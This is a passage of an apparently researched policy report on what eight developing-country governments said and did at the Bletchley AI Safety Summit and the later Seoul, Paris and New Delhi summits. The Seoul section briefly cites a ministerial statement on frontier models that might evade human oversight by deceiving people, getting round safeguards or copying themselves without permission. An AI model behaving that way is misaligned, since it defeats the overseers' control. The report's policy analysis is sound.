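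On the second day Patria spoke in the ministerial session on risks, which India's minister also attended. He said that the only way to prepare for the future of AI was to understand and reduce its risks, and he proposed three foundations for working together:

- **Policy:** rules on AI should benefit everyone, and should help to close the digital divide and encourage technology transfer, which means passing on know-how, equipment or rights to use a technology.
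- **Platform:** discussions of AI safety should take place in inclusive multilateral forums where everyone involved can raise concerns openly.
- **People:** countries must develop their workforces.

His main recommendation was "affirmative action" to develop AI in developing countries. He wanted technology transfer and for global companies to work with local ones. This went further than the Declaration, in which governments only welcomed policies that could help developing countries. But he named no technology, company or sum of money, so a company could claim to have complied by training a few Indonesian engineers.

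In the session on opportunities, Patria said the Indonesian government had an AI system for identifying and countering disinformation and was developing another to analyse language. He said the health ministry planned to use AI with national health data, and that his own ministry was training civil servants and some private-sector workers in AI. A government system for countering disinformation has risks, especially with an election due in February 2024, but the magazine doesn't report him discussing them.

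Patria's most pointed remarks were about who writes international texts on AI. In a statement ANTARA received the day after the summit, he proposed discussing communiqués more openly, with all countries invited. Indonesia Business Post's *The Ministry of Communications and Informatics promotes 3P approach* adds that Indonesia wanted "sufficient time for all invited countries" at future meetings. The article doesn't name the summit, but it closely matches his remarks there.

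This may have been a complaint about the Bletchley Declaration. Britain's drafting timetable had left governments at most nine days to agree the wording, which isn't long for a ministry that has to study the text in a foreign language and consult other departments. But Patria didn't mention the drafting in the published remarks, and he thanked Britain for holding the summit.

He also wanted more countries at future summits, and thought more would come if the meetings resembled those of the UN or the G20. The UN has 193 member states, but the G20, which Indonesia had chaired in 2022, had only 19 member countries, fewer than attended Bletchley. A summit on the G20 model would have included Indonesia but excluded most developing countries. Patria probably had something closer to the UN in mind, because he also promised Indonesian support for South-South cooperation (cooperation among developing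 countries).

In *Kominfo Next* he describes the Declaration as setting out four mandatory principles: AI must be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. All four words come from the opening paragraph of the text the UK government published, well before the sentence on catastrophic harm, but nothing in that text is legally binding. His ministry was then drafting ethical guidelines for companies that use AI, based partly on UNESCO's recommendation, so he may have been looking for principles he could use at home.

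"Safety" may also have meant something different to him. ANTARA later reported, in November 2023, that Indonesia had called for AI security that would guarantee the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data. These are the standard aims of information security, which protects computer systems from intruders and failures. Indonesian often uses the same word, *keamanan*, for safety and security, so an Indonesian official can discuss "AI safety" and mean mainly the protection of data.

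### The Philippines: skills, access and agile government

Akerele-Ogunsiji is the only known source for what Ivan John Uy, the Philippine secretary of information and communications technology, said at Bletchley. According to her notes, he spoke of "accelerating digital skills, upskilling, and reskilling", protecting cyberspace and the need for a comprehensive AI strategy. She also describes a Philippine policy model called EUREKA, which includes universal digital access and agile government, meaning one that can adapt quickly as technology changes.

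As in her account of Tijani, Uy's views are hard to separate from her own, and she doesn't say which session he spoke in.

EUREKA, at least, has a second source. Batapa-Sigue (2025), in *Promoting Trust in Ethical Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, writes that she introduced the framework in 2023, when she was an undersecretary in Uy's department. She gives its six parts as:

- empowerment and education;
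- universal access;
- responsible design and use of AI;
- ethical innovations;
- a knowledge-driven society;
- agile governance.

The Nigerian notes have the same six headings in slightly different words, and attach "design" to ethical innovation instead of responsible AI, the sort of slip people make when taking notes. This makes it more likely that Uy did present the framework, but the words she puts in quotation marks may not be exactly his.

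In the notes, the framework is a "blueprint", but Batapa-Sigue calls it a framework for policy discussion. If she is right, Uy was presenting topics for debate rather than a programme with a budget.

The emphasis on skills makes sense for the Philippines, where call centres and other outsourced office work employ well over a million people. Much of this work is answering questions and handling documents, which language models can partly do. Batapa-Sigue argued in 2025 that training could protect existing jobs and help people into new ones. Uy may have had the same concern at Bletchley, but the notes don't record his reasons.

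His department had other interests before the summit. The UK government's report of the October roundtable in Manila lists training, data literacy, transparency and knowledge exchange among the objectives for Philippine participation. Batapa-Sigue also spoke there about guarding against the misuse of AI and developing "coherent and clear standards and metrics". These remarks are much closer to Britain's interest in testing models than anything in the notes on Uy.

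The British embassy hosted the roundtable and published the account, so it may well have picked the comments that suited the summit. Akerele-Ogunsiji had her own priorities. She subtitled her notes "Reflections, Notes & Lessons for Africa" and had good reason to record what Uy said about skills and access. A release from Uy's department could show whether he also discussed misuse or testing, but none about his remarks has been found.

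### Brazil

No remarks by Brazil's delegation are known, and neither are the names of its delegates. Other delegations' accounts sometimes reveal who attended by naming the people their ministers met, but neither the account from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications nor the Indian one mentions a meeting with a Brazilian.

No statement on the summit from Brazil's foreign or science ministry has been found either, though one may exist in Portuguese. It is therefore unclear which ministry was in charge, or whether Brazil sent a minister, an official or a diplomat already in London.

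Brazilian politics at the time suggests what a delegate might have said. In May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate, introduced a bill to regulate AI according to risk. It would have banned some uses, placed duties on companies and public bodies that used high-risk systems, and given people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and the right to contest them. These rules mostly addressed harms such as an unfair refusal of credit.

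Brazil was also due to take over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2023. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had chosen hunger and inequality, sustainable development and the reform of international institutions as its priorities. A Brazilian delegate could easily have raised any of these at an AI summit.

But none of this is evidence of what Brazil said at Bletchley. The bill came from the Senate, not from Lula's government, and a delegate from the science ministry might have talked about research instead. Brazil's calls for the UN to lead on AI governance came later, so they aren't evidence either.

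### Chile and the Santiago Declaration

A Chilean delegate probably attended the summit, but here too no name, remark or ministry statement about it has come to light. Chile's aims for AI policy that autumn are much better documented, because it hosted a regional meeting on the subject on 23 and 24 October.

Chile's science ministry organised the meeting with UNESCO and CAF, a Latin American development bank. Ministers and senior officials there agreed the Santiago Declaration, a non-binding text on promoting ethical AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. Brazil and Chile were among its twenty signatories.

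The signatories built on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, whose principles include fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. They wanted AI to take account of the region's cultures and needs. They also agreed to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI for the region.

Human oversight is the principle closest to Britain's concern about loss of control. In UNESCO's recommendation, it means that a person or an organisation must remain responsible for what an AI system does, and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine. A typical failure would be a hospital following a program's advice without checking it. This resembles the gradual handover of decisions that worried British officials, but not their other fear, that a system would act to gain influence.

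The concern with local culture is further from the British agenda. A model trained mostly on English text may serve speakers of Quechua or Guaraní badly even if it does not help terrorists and people fully control it. Britain's planned safety tests might not detect this problem.

However, the two declarations are compatible. Brazil and Chile accepted both within about a week, and a government can worry about both biased software and engineered pathogens. The Santiago text shows which problems the region's ministers chose when they set their own agenda with UNESCO, but not that they thought Britain's concerns were unfounded.

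The UK government's Chair's Summary mentions the "recently agreed Santiago Declaration" once, without explaining it, in a list of initiatives that participants had brought up. The list also includes a Chinese initiative, a South Korean proposal and the African Union's planned AI strategy. The mention can't count as a Chilean statement. A Chilean or Brazilian delegate is the most obvious person to have raised the declaration, but UNESCO, which had helped organise the Santiago meeting, was also on the guest list.

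### What missing records can show

Brazil may have spoken at the summit even though no statements from it are recorded. Indonesia's deputy minister, Patria, spoke on both days and asked for changes to the summit itself, but the only record of this comes from statements his ministry sent to journalists and a magazine it published.

A speech might leave no trace for ordinary reasons other than Britain's unattributed summaries. Ministries publicise only some trips, usually in their own language. Web pages disappear, particularly when a government reorganises a ministry, as Indonesia later did with Patria's.

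If Brazil had publicly rejected the Declaration, journalists would almost certainly have reported it, and Britain could hardly have kept Brazil on the list. The lack of any such report is therefore good evidence that Brazil didn't publicly reject it. But a lack of reports doesn't show that Brazilian officials were silent in the roundtables, where one could have spoken for ten minutes about bias or loss of control without anyone outside the room hearing about it.

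Humans losing control of AI probably wasn't one of Patria's main themes, though he may have mentioned it in passing. The Indonesian ministry's accounts cover several of his contributions and include phishing and copyright, but not loss of control. The same inference is much weaker for Uy, because one participant's short summary could easily omit half of what he said.

It may still be possible to fill some of the gaps. Brazil and Chile have freedom of information laws, so researchers could ask the ministries for their delegates' names and any surviving speaking notes.

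## How far the statements departed from Britain's framing

Britain itself had put inequality on the programme, so a minister who talked about it at Bletchley was not necessarily disagreeing with the host. The range of subjects each minister covered is a more useful guide to how far they departed from Britain's framing. The five most relevant subjects are catastrophic harm or loss of control over AI, misuse, harms that AI was already causing, access to the technology and the capacity to use it, and who should make the rules. Britain had emphasised the first two most.

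### The eight governments and the host

In the table, "not said" means only that the available text does not mention the subject, and some of these texts are very short. "No record" means that no remark by the delegate has been found, though one may well exist in Portuguese or Spanish.

| Government | Text available | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Misuse | Present harms | Access and capacity | Who should make the rules |
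|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (host) | Speeches and official papers | Said | Said | Said, with less weight | Said, mainly as aid | Said |
| India | Press reports of a speech; official account of the second day | Not said | Said loosely ("weaponisation") | Said | Not said | Said |
| Brazil | None | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record |
| Chile | None | No record | No record | No record | No record | No record |
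| Kenya | One written quotation on aid | Not said | Not said | Not said | Said | Not said |
| Nigeria | Two sentences of a speech; a participant's notes; a written quotation on aid | Not said | Not said | Not said | Said | Not said |
| Rwanda | One written quotation on aid | Not said | Not said | Not said | Said | Not said |
| Indonesia | Ministry accounts of several contributions | Not said | Said | Said | Said | Said |
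| Philippines | A participant's notes | Not said | Said loosely (protecting cyberspace) | Not said | Said | Not said |

Six governments left texts, none of which mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control. This omission means almost nothing for Kenya and Rwanda, since each left only a quotation about aid. It means more for India and Indonesia, because the accounts cover several contributions from each. But both governments had accepted the Declaration's sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm", so their ministers were not rejecting the subject by leaving it out.

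A few entries could have been classified differently. IndiaAI reports that Chandrasekhar discussed a shared understanding of frontier risks, but gives no examples of those risks. Patria warned of unpredictable advances in AI, one of the host's three dangers, but the published accounts don't show him connecting them to mass harm. Tijani wanted AI to be safe, according to Condia, but named no particular harm. *UK Rallies Global Partners to Accelerate Development in Poorest Countries using AI* (Oluka, 2023) reproduces Ingabire's full quotation, which ends with the hope that Africans will be "at the forefront of shaping our own future". That could mean helping to write the rules, but the rest of the quotation is about producing technology, so it fits better under access and capacity.

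Five of the six governments raised access and capacity, though Kenya and Rwanda did so only in the press release on aid. Of the four governments with remarks from the summit itself, three (Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines) spoke about access or skills. The pattern therefore holds without the press release, but the sample is very small. The exception was India, whose minister was promoting a digital economy that he said was already growing fast.

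Only India and Indonesia discussed who should make the rules. India's Chandrasekhar wanted a coalition of nations, probably democratic ones, while Indonesia's Patria wanted inclusive multilateral forums.

### Harris, van Huffelen and the critics in rich countries

Ministers from richer countries also departed from the British emphasis, some more bluntly than those from developing countries, so the table does not suggest a split between rich and poor.

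Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyber attacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence and required global action. She added that harms already happening "also feel existential" to many people. Her examples were an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She also thought disinformation could be an existential threat to democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

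Harris challenged the host more directly than any of the eight governments is reported to have done. She applied "existential", the word people used for the worst case, to a cancelled health plan. She didn't mention loss of control either, and both of the existential threats she named involve people using AI as a weapon.

She was also firmer than Sunak on regulation. She called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and wanted Congress to legislate, arguing that without strong oversight some technology companies put profit ahead of the public.

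Harris offered poorer countries less. She hoped AI would help with food insecurity and promised to work with governments "from the Global North to the Global South", but she also intended American domestic policy to be a model for the world, which the governments of countries such as Kenya or Indonesia might not have welcomed. Akerele-Ogunsiji credits her with a remark about bridging the digital divide. It isn't in the London transcript, so Harris may have made it at Bletchley the next day.

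Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, told reporters about the first day's closed roundtables, according to Computer Weekly. She compared AI companies' presentations of their safety policies to "school kids marking their own homework". Sunak had made much the same complaint the week before, but he wanted governments to test models and not rush into legislation. Van Huffelen left the sessions believing that "we need to regulate as fast as we can".

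She noticed a tension in what the companies wanted. They asked for more time to study their models before any regulation, but also wanted to put products on the market because only ordinary users could test them properly. She said this did not give her much comfort.

Van Huffelen also called for more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, and for more voices from the Global South, because some research suggested that generative AI would widen global divides. Indonesia's minister is the only representative of the eight governments known to have made a similar request.

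Campaigners and academics in rich countries shared the complaint about priorities. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), British and American participants urged governments to regulate well-established harms instead of focusing narrowly on frontier models. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that an exceptional body of research on AI ethics and regulation was "effectively being ignored" because of the summit's focus, according to Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024). He overstated this a little, because a roundtable and much of the official discussion paper dealt with societal harms. He also asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate risks they already understood, which is close to Chandrasekhar's argument from social media.

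### Wu Zhaohui and China's claim to speak for others

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke in the same opening plenary as Chandrasekhar. He said countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and set up a testing system based on levels of risk, according to a Reuters report carried by RTHK, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Both points fit the British agenda closely.

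ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* quotes other remarks in which he asked for more "representation and voice of developing countries" in AI governance. He also wanted to narrow the gap in countries' ability to govern AI, and to make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms. A government can evidently worry about losing control of AI and also want a bigger say for poorer countries, so ministers who asked for access did not necessarily doubt the danger.

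China had its own reasons for saying this. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation used the summit to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Beijing had launched on 18 October. CGTN (2023) presented China as taking part "as a developing country". Before the summit opened, China Daily relayed a state television report that Wu was expected to reflect the Global South's general concerns about AI. These outlets are all state media, and they present China as the natural representative of developing countries.

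There is no public sign that any of the eight governments had asked Wu to speak for them. India would probably have objected, given Chandrasekhar's preference for rules agreed among democracies. Wu's speech is good evidence of Chinese policy, but not of Brazilian or Kenyan policy.

Opinion on open-source AI didn't divide neatly by country or by national wealth. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, asked how anyone could prevent the misuse of large models that were open to everyone. The UK government warned in its summary of his session that a developer can't withdraw an open model after releasing it. Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, was closer to Wu's position. He didn't want to "discard open source upfront", because it had helped with transparency and democratic governance in earlier technologies, according to Science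 and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023).

The most distinctive requests from the eight governments concerned who builds AI. Ingabire wanted Africans to produce it, and Patria wanted companies to pass on technology to developing countries. Harris and van Huffelen spoke about the people AI harms and whose views are heard, but neither is known to have talked about producing AI in poorer countries. Wu came closer to these requests when he called for sharing AI knowledge. So did the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama. According to Akerele-Ogunsiji's notes, he argued that countries should adapt one another's working systems instead of each starting from scratch.

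The unequal length of the texts limits all these comparisons. Harris's transcript covers a sixteen-minute speech, and China's science ministry published Wu's speech on its website, according to Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. Only two sentences of Tijani's speech are available, and he may have mentioned bioweapons or facial recognition in the rest.

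### What came up in the closed sessions

The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables. Apart from remarks by people who were there, the only account of the discussions is Britain's own, in its summaries of each roundtable and the Chair's Summary of the whole event.

By that account, the main subjects in the table also came up in closed sessions. The UK government's summary of the session on national policy mentions a "particular need for building capacity across governments", perhaps through shared resources, and action on the digital divide through education and skills. The next day, ministers discussed using AI to reduce poverty and respond to humanitarian crises, according to the UK government. The Chair's Summary also includes a concern about developing countries' access to the technology stack.

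Participants went further than the Declaration on other subjects. They wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and they discussed the danger of monopolies. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The summary of the session on loss of control mentions the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

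These points cannot be reliably matched to particular ministers, because "participants" covers about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and charities. The point about technology access resembles what Patria said, and the one about legal duties resembles what Chandrasekhar or van Huffelen said. But Britain's statement that participants had raised the difficulties of developing countries could refer to a Rwandan minister, a Chinese minister or an American professor. Akerele-Ogunsiji, who represented no government, says she made arguments of this kind in two of the roundtables.

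The summaries are also vague about how many people or delegations held a view. For example, they report only that "some participants" considered access to data and computing power critical to AI safety.

Officials had to condense hours of discussion into a few bullet points, and they published the first day's summaries that same day. The roundtable chairs reported back on a livestream at the end of that day, and their remarks included points that the summaries left out. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, kept inclusivity until last "because it's the most important" and said it had come up "again and again" in other people's discussions, according to Computer Weekly. She described large geographical differences in who gets to speak, who does research and who benefits. The UK government's summary of her session includes a call for "geographical and linguistic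 inclusion" and for many voices to be heard, but it omits her view that the subject was the most important.

Tino Cuéllar, who chaired the session on international action, stressed on the livestream that AI must not become "a province in the Global North". The published summary of his session has the milder aim of sharing AI's benefits in ways that narrow global inequalities. The discussions may well have been sharper than the documents suggest.

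The summaries are still useful evidence of what people discussed at Bletchley. Britain had little reason to invent objections to its own emphasis, so if it reported that people wanted present harms treated as urgently as frontier risks, somebody almost certainly said so. But the summaries are not evidence of what Kenya or Brazil said there, except mainly on the few points attributed to every country present, such as the welcome for the expert report.

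### Consensus, polite divergence or token inclusion

Comments by participants and commentators suggest three readings of the developing countries' part in the summit. The first is that the agreement at Bletchley was a real consensus. The second is that developing countries politely signed a British text while caring about other things. The third is that Britain wanted their names more than their views. These readings mostly concern different parts of the summit (the text, the speeches and the decisions), so more than one can be right.

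Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a commentary for the Blavatnik School of Government that the summit "moved the world forward on AI safety". Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group with members from industry, universities and civil society, chaired the session on national policy. She wrote in the Partnership's *UK AI Safety Summit* that she was impressed to see governments "who are not often around the usual AI tables", and reported that her group clearly recognised the need to avoid a choice between current and future harms.

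The best evidence for consensus is the Declaration, which the United States, China and all eight governments accepted without any published reservation. At least some of the press in those countries took its catastrophic language at face value. The Guardian Nigeria's headline described an effort by Nigeria, Britain and China to avoid catastrophic harm from AI, so its readers could see this as their own government's cause.

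The Declaration left open how likely a catastrophe was. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the summit that there was "a wide range of beliefs in this room" about the certainty and severity of the risks, according to Computer Weekly. The Chair's Summary also records a range of views on which risks should come first. The consensus covered only the existence of the danger and the need to study it, not how it ranked among other problems.

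ITPro comes closest to the second reading, arguing that civil discussion at Bletchley was secondary to a "glaring international divergence" over the future of AI. It was referring mostly to competition among the big powers and their separate plans for legislation. Akerele-Ogunsiji's notes are more useful on developing countries, because she ran the only organisation at the summit based in one of the eight.

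Akerele-Ogunsiji thanks Britain for the invitation and summarises the session on loss of control without objecting to it. Her recommendations for Nigeria and the rest of Africa are mostly about education, data centres and fast internet connections, inclusive policy, health care, farming, and training in AI ethics. She defines AI safety more broadly than Britain did, arguing that it goes beyond making systems do what they are supposed to do and must include ethical principles that fit local cultural values and international human rights standards. By her definition, a fully controllable model could still be unsafe for Nigeria if it violated those principles.

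Her recommendations and Patria's requests are the strongest evidence for polite divergence, but wanting something else as well does not necessarily mean disagreeing. Harris and van Huffelen departed from the British emphasis less politely than any of the eight ministers is known to have done, and Harris still called the extreme threats profound. Tijani's request for access gives no good reason to infer more dissent than Harris's list of everyday harms does.

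A later commentary, Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, also disputes the idea that safety and development conflict. ("Global Majority" means roughly the same countries as "Global South".) It argues that AI policy discussions, including the summits from Bletchley to Paris in 2025, have encouraged people to see safety as delaying the benefits of AI. If that view is mistaken, a minister who asks for labs and skills may be asking for part of what makes AI safe to use.

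The third reading, token inclusion, is harder to find in what people from developing countries said. Akerele-Ogunsiji warned against excluding most of a technology's beneficiaries from shaping it, which is the principle behind this reading, but she took her own invitation as a sign of recognition. Patria came closer to making the accusation when he asked for communiqués to be discussed more openly with all the invited countries, though he also thanked Britain.

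The case that the eight developing countries departed from Britain's framing rests mainly on who took part in what. None of the eight joined the UK government's statement on safety testing, while ten of the other twenty countries in the Declaration did. The choice of roundtable chairs also supports it. Britain published summaries of eleven roundtables held over the two days, and their chairs came from the governments of Britain, Canada and Singapore, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and three organisations based in the United States. None came from the eight governments or from organisations in their countries.

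However, Britain also left several rich countries out of the testing agreement. Switzerland and Israel had accepted the Declaration but were not included, and the Netherlands, Ireland and Spain were covered only through the European Union. China was also absent, despite its large AI industry. All eight governments also got a seat on the expert panel for Bengio's report, with the same formal rights as the United States, so their inclusion was more than symbolic. The narrower criticism is harder to answer, because the eight had a say in studying the risks of frontier AI but no visible part in deciding how to test for them.

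## What the eight governments did next, 2024 to 2026

Signing the Bletchley Declaration required little of a government, so its later conduct is better evidence of what it wanted. At three more summits by early 2026, the eight governments could accept or avoid language on severe risk. They could also send experts to the panel behind Bengio's report and build institutes to test models. In 2026 India also had to respond to AI systems that broke into Indian companies' computers.

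### Seoul and severe risk

South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, and made safety, innovation and inclusivity its priorities. Ministers from seven of the eight governments, all except Brazil, signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

The ministers went further on severe risk than their governments had at Bletchley. They recognised that a frontier model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw a similar danger in a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. A passage like this was cut from the Bletchley Declaration during drafting, but six months later seven of the eight governments accepted a more detailed one.

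Agreeing to the paragraph makes it harder to argue that these governments rejected the subject of severe risk. It doesn't show that the subject was a priority in Nigeria or Indonesia, because a ministry can agree to a paragraph without anyone senior caring about it.

The Seoul statement also covers testing. A smaller group, which included none of the eight, had made an agreement on testing at Bletchley. At Seoul, ministers planned to share test data and good practice through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". They also recognised that testing methods had to reflect different cultures and languages, which addresses part of the objection to leaving tests to London and Washington.

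The wording on capacity is a little firmer than the Declaration's. Governments that had only welcomed helpful policies at Bletchley were now "committed to promoting AI education", including through capacity building, and saw a need for joint research and training with developing countries. They still pledged no money and set no deadline.

It is less clear who went to Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only India, the Philippines and Rwanda from the eight as participants. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria are named in the ministerial statement but not on that list, and the same is true of Israel, Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Their ministers may have joined by video or agreed the text from home, or the list may be incomplete.

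Batapa-Sigue writes that ministers from all 27 countries met in Seoul, but she probably copied the list from the statement, because she names the countries in the same order, even putting Nigeria before New Zealand. She is a better source on her own department's secretary, Ivan John Uy, who represented the Philippines again.

China took part in the Seoul summit but isn't named in the ministerial statement, so a government could evidently attend without endorsing it. Brazil is named in neither document. The reason is unknown, but Brazil hadn't stopped taking part in the summits, since its foreign minister attended the next one.

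### Paris and a say in the rules

France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined there. India, China and more than 50 other countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which included a call to reduce inequalities and help developing countries.

Seven of the eight governments appear to have been among the first signatories of the Paris AI summit declaration. The Philippines apparently was not, though the French presidency said more countries might sign later. The United States and Britain did not sign and at first did not explain why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

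The earliest recorded remark by a Brazilian delegate at any of these summits seems to be from Mauro Vieira, Brazil's foreign minister. According to a ministry statement carried by O Mundo Diplomático, he warned that AI left without controls "in the hands of a few actors" could seriously harm democracy. He wanted institutions such as the UN to be involved, and an inclusive process for governing AI with "adequate representation of developing countries".

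Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, made a similar point in Paris the day before the main summit, at a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI. She wanted AI policies to "reflect the interests of developing countries", as Azhar reported in *Indonesia calls for inclusive and equitable AI governance* (2025). She listed privacy, data security and misuse among the problems. At another forum around that time, she called AI an opportunity, not a threat. This was much more optimistic than her ministry's position at Bletchley, where Nezar Patria had warned of several threats to humanity.

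The Philippines still emphasised skills and access. Its science secretary, Renato Solidum, spoke at a UNESCO session held alongside the summit. Ministers from Nigeria and Rwanda also took part. More than 49,000 people had trained in data science and AI under two national schemes, according to *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Solidum also described plans to widen access to AI infrastructure and expertise.

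Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in 2025. A Brookings commentary describes the declaration agreed there as "techno-optimist", with more attention to development than to systemic risk. As in Santiago in 2023, a region's governments set the agenda themselves.

### How New Delhi changed the agenda

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in the Global South, as Nolan noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India opened it to 300,000 people, compared with about 150 who attended Bletchley. In Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), two participants from the institution called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" and saw a change of purpose from safety to getting AI into use around the world.

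The organisers built the programme around seven themes: skills, access, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. At Bletchley, most of the roundtables on risks had dealt with the three dangers the British hosts had identified.

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a list of 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Immediately after the preamble, the endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that every country could "develop, adopt and deploy AI". They took note of a charter on spreading AI more widely, a platform for sharing successful uses and a guide to training workers. They also supported more AI education for the public and officials.

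These clauses would be as hard for a government to break as the one on developing countries in the Bletchley text, because the endorsers mostly "recognize" or "take note", and the declaration describes almost every scheme it mentions as voluntary. It contains no sum of money and no promise of computing power. ISAS, a Singapore research institute, credits India with bringing forward concerns such as capacity building and technology transfer (*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). That may be fair to the summit as a whole, but the phrases "capacity building", "technology transfer" and "developing countries" do not appear in the declaration.

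The declaration doesn't mention severe risks, weapons or human control of AI, and it doesn't contain the words "safety", "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic". Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" says that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. As remedies, it mentions technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks, "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools called the Trusted AI Commons.

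Bengio still presented his latest report in New Delhi, and AI companies made voluntary commitments on frontier AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). But the governments' New Delhi text did not name the "severe risks" they had recognised in Seoul.

The leaders of India and Brazil attended the summit, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), and Rwanda's Paula Ingabire spoke there. Nigeria is the only one of the eight missing from the list of endorsers, but this doesn't show that it objected. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU in late February, so at least one country joined late, and Nigeria may just not have dealt with the paperwork yet.

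| Government | Seoul: on participants list | Seoul: ministerial statement | Paris: known presence | Paris: statement | New Delhi: known presence | New Delhi: declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Co-host | Yes | Host | Yes |
| Brazil | No | No | Foreign minister | Yes | President | Yes |
| Chile | No | Yes | Not established | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | Not established | Yes | Not established | Yes |
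| Nigeria | No | Yes | Minister at UNESCO session | Yes | Not established | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | Yes | Minister at UNESCO session | Yes | Minister | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Minister | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | Yes | Minister at UNESCO session | Apparently not at first | Not established | Yes |

"Not established" is probably too cautious for New Delhi, because the declaration opens in the name of participants gathered there, though it doesn't list any delegates.

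### The expert panel and its report

All eight governments had nominated someone to the panel that advises on Bengio's report when Britain first set it up, and they largely stayed involved. By July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, Kenya had replaced Nusu Mwamanzi with Mary Kerema, another deputy director of ICT at the communications ministry. India, Brazil, Chile, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia had kept their original nominees. The Philippines was "awaiting nomination", as was Australia. (The page contains at least one mistake, because it gives South Korea's nominee the job title of Nigeria's.)

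The second full edition, published in February 2026, lists all eight among the countries that had nominated panel members (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), so the Philippines had presumably nominated someone by then. The United States, which still had a nominee in July 2025, isn't on the list.

The panel still only advised the writers, none of whom is listed with an institution in any of the eight countries. Two of the senior advisers are listed with institutions there, Teresa Ludermir in Brazil and Alvaro Soto in Chile. Organisations such as the Kenyan company Qhala and the Indian industry body NASSCOM reviewed drafts. People and organisations in the eight countries did take part, but mostly by reviewing what others had written.

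The report's scope also narrowed. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier and avoid overlap with a new UN scientific panel on AI. The report therefore dropped some of the subjects that most ministers had raised in 2023, while the summits were giving those subjects more attention.

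India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords. He drew attention to "dangerous capability thresholds", the levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, and to safety commitments that take effect when a model reaches them. No account of Rajeev Chandrasekhar's two days at Bletchley has him saying anything so close to the British agenda. Vaishnaw also wrote that for India and the Global South safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and called fair access to computing power and data essential. The declaration his government produced that month included access but left out the thresholds.

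In a statement on 26 May 2026, Indonesia's Patria cited the report as evidence that AI's rapid development raised serious questions, and said Indonesia was among the report's supporters, according to ANTARA (2026). He argued that AI safety could no longer be a secondary issue and had to become a core part of AI development.

That is a stronger claim than any he is known to have made at Bletchley. But the problems he named were security, ethics, governance, disinformation and the concentration of technological power, and he wanted AI controlled to protect society and democracy. In the published remarks, he doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, which both have sections in the report. He seems to have relied on the report's authority more than its contents to support concerns he already had.

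### Institutes and testing

Of the eight governments, India and Kenya took the most visible steps towards testing AI models, but neither is known to have made much progress.

Vaishnaw announced India's AI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. At the same event, he presented a scheme to provide more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre hands projects to universities and companies. IndiaAI says the institute will develop approaches to safety "relevant to the developing world".

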